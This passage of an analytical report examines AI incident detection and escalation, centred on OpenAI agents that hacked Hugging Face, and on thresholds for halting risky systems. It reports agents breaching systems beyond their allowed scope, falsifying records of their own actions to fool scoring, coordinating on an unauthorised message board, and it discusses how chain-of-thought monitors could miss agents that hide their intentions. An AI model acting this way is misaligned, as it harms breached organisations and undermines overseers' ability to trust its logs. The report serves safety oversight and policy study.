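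METR's investigation cannot settle how well OpenAI responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, own investigation or planned remedies, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was advising OpenAI. Most of what the public knows about the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

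OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could also refuse future access if it disliked the result. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and it said the report disclosed any important removals. But it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement calls about drafting and redactions. The objection is strongest on questions METR agreed not to ask. METR's findings about the agents are harder to dismiss, because many embarrass OpenAI.

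### Would OpenAI's newer monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their actions in their reasoning, which would have given a monitor plenty to flag. Some called the attack unauthorised or unethical, and METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records.

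However, it is a weak test of the monitor. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the system now in use includes those improvements, it has been tested on a case that helped to shape it. A fairer test would use incidents its designers had never seen. OpenAI's accounts also don't include a false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged almost every run would have caught this one too, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

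The claim also assumes that an alert leads to a halt. A day's warning would have given OpenAI enough time, since it would have begun stopping the runs within six hours even if it had responded no faster than it did on 19 July. But staff had received alerts 14 days and six days before the break-in, and both times the tests continued or soon restarted.

OpenAI's new rules address this weakness more directly than the monitor does. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour and start the 30-minute countdown to a default pause. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. It has promised clearer rules on who may stop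 a run and who may approve restarting it. It also paused some of its training while it strengthened its security.

Under the 30-minute rule, the decision of 27 June should have been the opposite. Responders had found an explanation for the alert, but the activity was real, so they could not have called it a false alarm. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and somebody has to decide which ones those are. OpenAI's example is a violation of a critical security boundary. Staff who saw the message board as a curiosity might have rated the alert as less severe, in which case the rule would not have applied.

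### Behaviour that leaves fewer traces

These agents were unusually easy to notice. They overloaded a service, set off security alerts and left tens of thousands of messages behind. Their victim was a technology company with AI-assisted detection and detailed logs. OpenAI still took 55 days from its team's first sighting to understand what was happening. A single agent that worked slowly and caused no outage, or one that did no visible damage, would have given OpenAI far fewer chances to notice it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

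The records may become less reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These cases were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automated scoring rather than people. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the disagreement bears on whether a monitor can trust what it reads. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsifications. It had also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

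Chain-of-thought monitoring is also limited because it works best when agents write down what they intend. The agents in this incident did so even when planning to deceive the scoring system. If a model left its intentions out of its written reasoning, monitors would have to infer them from its actions, which can be hard to judge one at a time.

Developers cannot count on agents to report one another. Some agents read the message board and declined to join the attack. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website based on METR's data, three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents tried.

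Nobody knows how many quieter incidents have gone unnoticed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases in which agents at major AI companies acted against their developers' or users' intentions. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

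## How warnings reach public authorities

When Hugging Face reported the July break-in to law enforcement, it could not yet say whose agents were responsible. Governments have a similar problem with most of their sources, because those who can warn them early often know little and those with full records can choose what to pass on.

| Channel | What it can see | How fast | Who can filter it |
|---|---|---|---|
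| Mandatory reports | The developer's own records | Days after the developer recognises an incident | The developer, which decides whether an event qualifies |
| Government testing institutes | A model's behaviour in their tests | At once for officials, later for the public | The developer, by limiting access before release |
| Embedded assessors | Internal records and staff, within an agreed scope | Weeks or months | The developer, through scope and redactions |
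| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job shows them | The same day, if they know whom to tell | Managers, contracts and fear of retaliation |
| Victims | Damage to their own systems | Hours or days after they notice | The victims, who may prefer to keep a breach quiet |
| Journalists | What their sources tell or show them | Days to months | Sources and editors |
| Open-source monitors | Public chat logs, network records, official filings | Rarely in real time | Users, who choose what to post |

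### Reporting deadlines

Developers see the most warning signs, so recent laws require them to report incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires them from companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The EU law sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice does for the companies that sign it.

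| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Largely the same as California's | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
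| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

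SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. Loss of control and stolen or altered model parameters count only if somebody dies or is injured. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in injured nobody, so it could qualify only under that category, and a developer would have many grounds to dispute whether it does. The EU Code is easier to apply to such a case because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

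All these reporting deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Under the EU Code, the developer must also know that its own model was involved. By then the incident has already been detected, at least if the developer understands what it has found, so even a one-hour deadline would not make detection faster.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Even if the company had been required to report that incident within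 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have received the report about seven months after the event. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, although it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

Reporting deadlines are more useful when a developer recognises a danger but keeps the system running. Officials then learn of the danger within days and can consider whether to intervene. But a developer that monitors its systems less will find fewer dangers to report. The fines do little to counter this, at least in the United States. California's maximum fine is $1 million, while Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion over five years in a single evaluation partnership.

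SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months by default. They give the state some view of internal-only models, though developers assess the risk and write the summaries themselves.

The public cannot yet judge how well the reporting system works. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of the reports California has received and cannot tell whether developers are reporting their serious incidents.

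Developers also influence how officials interpret an incident. AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, cited in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test rather than a sign of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. A legislator who had read only the letter to Congress would have had little reason to worry about the model itself.

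### Whistleblowers and journalists

An employee can warn a government before the developer decides that anything reportable has happened. California's SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They may report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior inside the company, and the company may not use contracts to stop them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

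However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a model's dangerous behaviour may not break any law. The standard of proof is also hard to meet when warning signs first appear. The OpenAI staff who saw agents leaving one another notes in late May could hardly have shown a substantial danger to the public at that point.

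The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. In 2025, Somani and colleagues recommended that governments set up disclosure channels and safeguards for developers' employees, which California and the EU have partly done.

Employees can also talk to the press, but SB 53 does not protect them if they do. Journalists can report events without relying on the developer's account, as Reuters did when it interviewed four people about the July break-in. But they usually learn of a problem late, because someone who knows about it must first be willing to talk.

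### Tests by government institutes

When a government institute runs the test itself, it doesn't have to wait for a developer's report. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise, in which it was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's own analysis came eleven weeks after the institute's.

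The result does not show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use, because it was running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. The institute had also deliberately left internet access on, as it then did for all such tests, so the test itself caused some harm. The institute has since changed that practice.

Government testers also see only the models they receive and the situations they think to create. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. AISI's tests also would not have revealed the message board at OpenAI, which grew out of the company's own training runs and evaluations.

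### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can examine a company's daily operations if the company gives them access. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies used internally, but it covered a single month. Anthropic's January incident had already happened by then, but Anthropic did not know about it.

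METR has since looked at Anthropic more closely. In August Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks of its models and gave METR the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

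Some of the examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. The review was itself limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

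METR had much better access for two reports it published on 5 November. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

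Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. But readers, including officials who have only the published version, have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

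Anthropic has promised narrower redactions in future. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff get roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November reports, so these terms apparently did not yet apply to them.

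In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In an emergency, a delay could do more damage than a redaction, because a redacted warning can still prompt officials to ask questions.

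Critics doubt that such assessors can be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October terms remove the veto but do not resolve the other objections. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a regulator that can act on their findings, whereas METR can only publish.

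Funding is a further problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November work. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic will directly fund embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, although Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Stanciuc found no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so a government cannot count on hearing from them.

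### Signals that nobody has to share

Open-source monitoring does not need a developer's permission. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. Some are easy to collect, such as chat transcripts that users post when a system deceives or manipulates them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory has used such transcripts to document hundreds of incidents. Monitors can also look for an agent that does far more than its task requires, or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose.

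The specialists had the most confidence in unusual data-centre traffic as a possible sign of an agent acting without permission, though this signal is harder to reach. Advanced agents usually depend on large models that run in a small number of companies' data centres, so each step of an agent's reasoning sends traffic there. But the cloud providers and other companies that can see this traffic are not the ones watching for AI dangers. SB 53 puts the duty to report on developers, so a cloud provider that noticed something odd in a customer's traffic would have no duty under that act to tell anyone.

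It is hard to accept Bollinger and colleagues' claim that monitors can follow all the paper's priority signals with existing methods and without developers' cooperation. They rate the chance of spotting an AI system that copies itself across data centres as low unless regulators have special access, and they concede that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time. Many of the most informative traces are in private logs. Outside monitoring of network traffic would also be of little use against agents that stay on their developer's own machines, or against an open-weight model on a private computer.

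They propose formal data-sharing between infrastructure companies and independent monitors, and an international monitoring body that industry does not fund. This body could also examine AI systems after release, when laboratory testing has ended. In December 2025, a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix at Amazon's cloud business decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues also found that people review an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful, so the staff best placed to report a problem may become less likely to notice it.

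### When a report becomes an emergency

A warning that reaches the right office can still stall there if officials have no agreed threshold for an emergency. Somani and colleagues identified this gap in their RAND report. They also found that developers' safety frameworks handled escalation differently, and that experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs matter most. Two companies could therefore see the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions about whether to alert a government.

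RAND published these findings in July 2025, before SB 53 became law. The new rules address part of the problem by defining which incidents a developer must report, but they do much less to determine what happens after a report. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but does not have to, and the act sets no level of danger at which the state must treat an incident as an emergency. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and developers to rehearse their escalation plans regularly.

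## How much evidence justifies a halt

Wherever officials set the threshold for treating a warning as an emergency, they risk two errors. They may stop a safe system, which hurts the people who rely on it and benefits no one, or leave a dangerous one running. More evidence makes both errors less likely, but collecting it uses up the time available to respond. With the evidence they already have, officials can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely.

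### A rule for acting under uncertainty

Which error to risk depends on what each would cost. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous and C the cost of a needless halt. Let L be the loss that a justified halt prevents, after subtracting the disruption from the halt itself. An official who halts the system faces an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, which is the cost of a false alarm multiplied by its probability. An official who lets it run faces an expected cost of p × L. Halting is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by C + L gives the rule:

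**halt when p > C/(C + L).**

Suppose hospitals use an AI system to recommend drug doses, and a few odd recommendations suggest that the latest update is faulty. Suspending the system for a week would cost $10 million in extra staff time if the system is safe, and would prevent $190 million in harm if it is faulty. The hospitals should therefore suspend it if the chance of a fault is above 10/(10 + 190), or 5%. If engineers put that chance at 8%, letting the system run has an expected cost of $15.2 million and suspending it $9.2 million, so the hospitals should suspend it even though it is probably safe. If the preventable harm were only $30 million, the threshold would be 25% and they should keep using the system while they investigate.

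Under the same formula, a threshold of 95% makes sense only if C is 19 times L, meaning that a needless halt does 19 times as much damage as a missed danger. Few people would defend that ratio for a product that might be killing its users.

Whether a shorter halt requires less evidence depends on how the harm unfolds. When harm is steady, a halt half as long causes about half as much disruption but also prevents half as much harm, so officials need the same evidence. When a thief is partway through copying secret files, an hour's pause might prevent the whole loss, so a weak suspicion is enough. A pause also gives investigators time to learn more, a benefit the simple formula leaves out.

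Estimating C and L is harder than doing the arithmetic. A needless halt hurts customers and companies immediately, and they complain, while the people helped by a justified halt may never know that it protected them. Officials who listen mainly to complaints will therefore tend to overestimate C and underestimate L.

### When most alarms are false

Officials also need to estimate p, the probability that a system is dangerous, and even a good test can mislead them about it. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, 10 of them dangerous, and a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The test would flag nine dangerous systems and about 50 safe ones, so only about 15% of the flagged systems would be dangerous.

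Safe systems outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms among the safe ones produces most of the alarms. The share of all systems that are dangerous is called the base rate. If it were 10% instead of 1%, two thirds of the alarms would be true.

Whether to act on an alarm when 85% of alarms are false depends on how the harm of halting a safe system compares with the harm of running a dangerous one. In the hospital example, where the threshold was 5%, a 15% chance of danger would justify a suspension. With a threshold of 25%, it would justify only further testing. If a second test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, a second alarm would raise the probability to about 77%. Such independence is hard to achieve, though, because a harmless system that writes alarming text might set off both tests for the same reason.

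### Years between the first report and withdrawal

Medicines provide the longest record of how regulators act on warnings. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers products that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median delay between the first published report of a harmful reaction and the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For medicines launched after 1960 it was three years, and within that group the delay did not consistently shorten over time.

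The newer a medicine was, the sooner after its launch a report of harm appeared. But medicines with earlier reports were not withdrawn any sooner after those reports, so better detection did little to shorten the decision lag.

From 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because the study's last withdrawals date from 2013, so a medicine launched in 2005 could not show a ten-year delay.

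A demand for proof cannot explain all of the delay, because regulators were evidently able to act on weak evidence but often took years to do it. In 71% of withdrawals, the best evidence available beforehand was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only about 7%. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators had trouble judging whether the medicine had caused the reaction and enforced their rules inconsistently. Authorities in different countries also reached different decisions, with 179 of the products leaving the market in only one country and 43 leaving it worldwide.

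The study covers only medicines that were eventually withdrawn, so it cannot show how many alarming reports were about safe ones. Fewer than 2% of the new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. A regulator that banned every medicine after its first bad report would probably deprive patients of many good ones. The researchers instead recommend starting formal studies soon after the first reports, and temporarily suspending or restricting a medicine when a full withdrawal would be premature.

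### Vioxx, 2000 to 2004

The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Its maker, Merck, compared a high dose with an older painkiller, naproxen, in a trial called VIGOR. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial had 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut injuries as those on naproxen. They also had more heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the rates as 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000.

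VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation and maintained that its drug was safe. Graham (2004), who worked in the FDA's drug safety office, told US senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that a 2002 study had found no such protective effect. The FDA had Merck add the heart risk to the label in April 2002, but Graham said this did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, more than four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results. Another Merck trial had by then found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx than among those on a placebo.

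Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30–40% of these patients had probably died. He got this range by applying the risks seen in Merck's two trials to the drug's American users. His own study of California patients gave a much lower estimate of nearly 28,000 cases, which he called extremely conservative. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* mentions a possible 1.3 million cases worldwide, but that figure applies one trial's excess risk to all 80 million users, including any who took the drug only briefly. All these totals cover the drug's whole time on the market. About 80% of that time came after the FDA had the VIGOR results, so most of the harm probably occurred after that point too.

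Graham blamed the FDA's standard of proof. He said the agency treated a drug on the market as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was unsafe, although most people would take an umbrella if the chance of rain were 80%. By the rule above, they should take one even at a much lower chance, because carrying an umbrella is so little trouble.

The comparison is a little loose. A 95% standard in statistics limits how often a study flags a harmless drug, but it does not make a flagged drug 95% likely to be harmful. The imaginary test above also had a 5% false positive rate, yet only 15% of its alarms were true. Graham's main complaint still holds, because the FDA was using a standard designed to keep useless drugs off the market to decide whether a possibly deadly drug should stay on it.

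An official in 2000 who thought the two explanations of VIGOR equally likely would have put p at 50%. At that probability, a halt is right unless a needless halt would do more harm than a justified one would prevent. A halt would have done some harm, because patients would have gone back to painkillers that injure the stomach more often. Banning only the high dose, as Graham thought the FDA should have done, would have caused much less harm.

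Graham was criticising his own managers, so his testimony is one side of a dispute. He said one of them called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. He also described a conflict of interest that does not depend on anybody's motives. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, so each withdrawal meant admitting an earlier decision had been wrong.

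### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

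In the risk analysis, published by the House Transportation Committee, the FAA estimated that even with the directive in force, the MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing more than 2,900 people, if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the crash, bringing the fleet to 387.

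Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying that "the FAA rolled the dice on the safety of the traveling public." The agency replied that it had used the analysis to validate its directive. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash at the time. But he later wrote that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS, and had already decided that Boeing must change the design.

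The prediction of 15 crashes was a weaker case for grounding than it sounds, because it assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If all of them flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. With a few hundred aircraft in service, the chance of a crash before July 2019 would have been only about 2%. An official who trusted that figure could reasonably have hesitated to ground the fleet for seven months.

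There was reason to trust the risk analysis's figure less. The Lion Air crash had come after fewer than 500 aircraft-years of flying, so the analysis implied that either the crash was very bad luck or the directive had made the aircraft about 20 times safer. It also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly if MCAS activated by mistake. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to such an activation in a simulator, when FAA guidance allowed for four, and had judged the outcome "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, said he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

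On 10 March 2019, a MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157 people. The airline grounded its remaining MAX aircraft that day. China's regulator issued the first national grounding order on 11 March, and most other aviation authorities followed. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after new evidence showed similarities between the two crashes.

The authorities that first grounded the MAX had no proof that its two crashes shared a cause, but two crashes of a new model in less than five months were unlikely to be chance. The FAA had more information than any of them, but it had also certified the aircraft, so it had the same conflict of interest that Graham described at the drug regulator. The FAA can act much faster. In January 2024, it grounded another version of the MAX the day after an accident that killed nobody.

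### The case for precaution

Vioxx and the 737 MAX both suggest that regulators should act earlier. The European Environment Agency (EEA) has argued this for many other hazards in two volumes called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. According to the EEA's *Introduction* (2013), the first volume, published in 2001, examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm from past threats to health and the environment.

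The argument rests on the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee argues that timely policy needs less evidence than scientists need to establish a cause. He thinks the principle matters most for emerging technologies, because people know little about them. Evidence may also be lacking because few people have looked for it. Over two decades, the EU spent only about 3% of its €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their potential hazards.

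In three of the EEA's cases, regulators acted promptly on evidence from just four to seven patients with very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts. So few cases were enough because the conditions were unusual. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common, so thousands of additional ones did not stand out. Some harms from AI are likewise easier to notice than others. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, somebody has to explain it, but if a chatbot slightly worsened its users' depression, the effect would be hard to separate from other causes.

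In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had presented as overreactions, and agreed with that description in only four. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. These findings count against the view of critics who expect precaution to produce many false alarms.

This is weaker evidence for precaution than it appears. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. The first condition excluded the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because no regulator had restricted it, although fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. The second puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who alleges a false alarm, much as the FDA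 put one on anyone who alleged a danger. The 88 cases were also complaints, so they cannot show what share of all precautionary measures were mistaken.

One of the four accepted cases, the American swine flu programme of 1976, also shows that it can be reasonable to act on what proves to be a false alarm. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of that loss, the threshold for acting was 135/(135 + 1,950), or about 6.5%. On those figures, which leave out the harm from the vaccine, officials who saw a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic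 were right to act. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer, but the programme's leaders thought distribution would then take too long.

### Precaution has victims too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the principle, which calls for regulation even when the evidence of harm is speculative. He objects that "it leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all.

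Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, points out that longer tests of new medicines protect patients from unsafe drugs but leave other patients without effective ones while they wait. A ban may also push people towards something worse, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. The expense of regulation may also cause deaths, because it can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million spent, but acknowledges that researchers dispute the effect.

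Halting an AI system can deprive patients and businesses of a useful service, and users may switch to a less safe product. Precautions can also hinder safety work. In one small example, the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's investigators when they tried to analyse the July attack.

Sunstein and Gee disagree less than they seem to. Sunstein calls weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, "unobjectionable and important". Gee lists poor analysis of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting among the obstacles to using the principle well. Both could accept the C/(C + L) rule, with the victims of precaution counted in C and the victims of delay in L. They differ more over which mistakes people tend to make. Gee points to companies that defend hazardous products and regulators that wait too long, while Sunstein points to a public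 that focuses on vivid dangers, forgets how unlikely they are and overlooks the benefits it would lose.

The rule is hardest to use when L is enormous. If a system might kill millions of people, the threshold falls close to zero, and almost any suspicion seems to justify a halt. Sunstein's objection is strongest here, because someone can usually imagine a halt leading to catastrophe too, such as by letting a rival's more dangerous system take the lead. Officials then need evidence that one catastrophe is more likely than the other, not just a story about how it might happen.

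### When small incidents make danger seem normal

A run of harmless incidents can push people's estimate of p in the wrong direction. Suppose an AI agent gets past its limits ten times and nobody is hurt. Staff could conclude that the limits do not work, or that getting past them does not matter. The second conclusion is more comfortable and lets the work continue. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying how NASA came to accept damaged seals on space shuttles before the Challenger disaster of 1986.

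Ten harmless incidents are weak evidence of safety. If each had a 5% chance of causing serious harm, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of the ten did. The eleventh would be as dangerous as the first, but staff would now have a record of ten apparent successes. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten harmless incidents cannot rule out a 25% chance of serious harm per incident.

False alarms add to the problem. If only 15% of alarms are true, staff who dismiss the next one will usually be right, and each correct dismissal makes them more confident. OpenAI's staff may have reasoned this way on 27 June, when they saw agents using an unauthorised message board and advised against stopping the run. One safeguard is to record what the system did in each incident and how bad the result could have been, so that a lucky outcome does not count as a success.

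### How AI differs from drugs and aircraft

Medicine regulators can estimate the base rate of dangerous drugs from decades of approvals and withdrawals. Frontier models are few and recent, and nobody knows what share of them are dangerous. With the imaginary test described earlier, an expert who starts from a base rate of 0.1% should conclude after an alarm that the chance of danger is about 2%, while one who starts from 10% should conclude that it is 67%. If the threshold for a halt is 5%, the two will disagree about whether to halt even though they accept the same test result. Such disputes are hard to settle quickly. People also contested the evidence behind the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

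AI systems also change while people are studying them. A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 contained the same drug as one sold in 1999, so evidence could accumulate for years. An AI developer may replace a model within months, or change its instructions and tools overnight, and nobody can be sure that earlier results still apply. The 737 MAX had a similar problem. Boeing gave MCAS much greater control over the aircraft in March 2016, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training were still judging the earlier design because they did not learn of the change until after the Lion Air crash.

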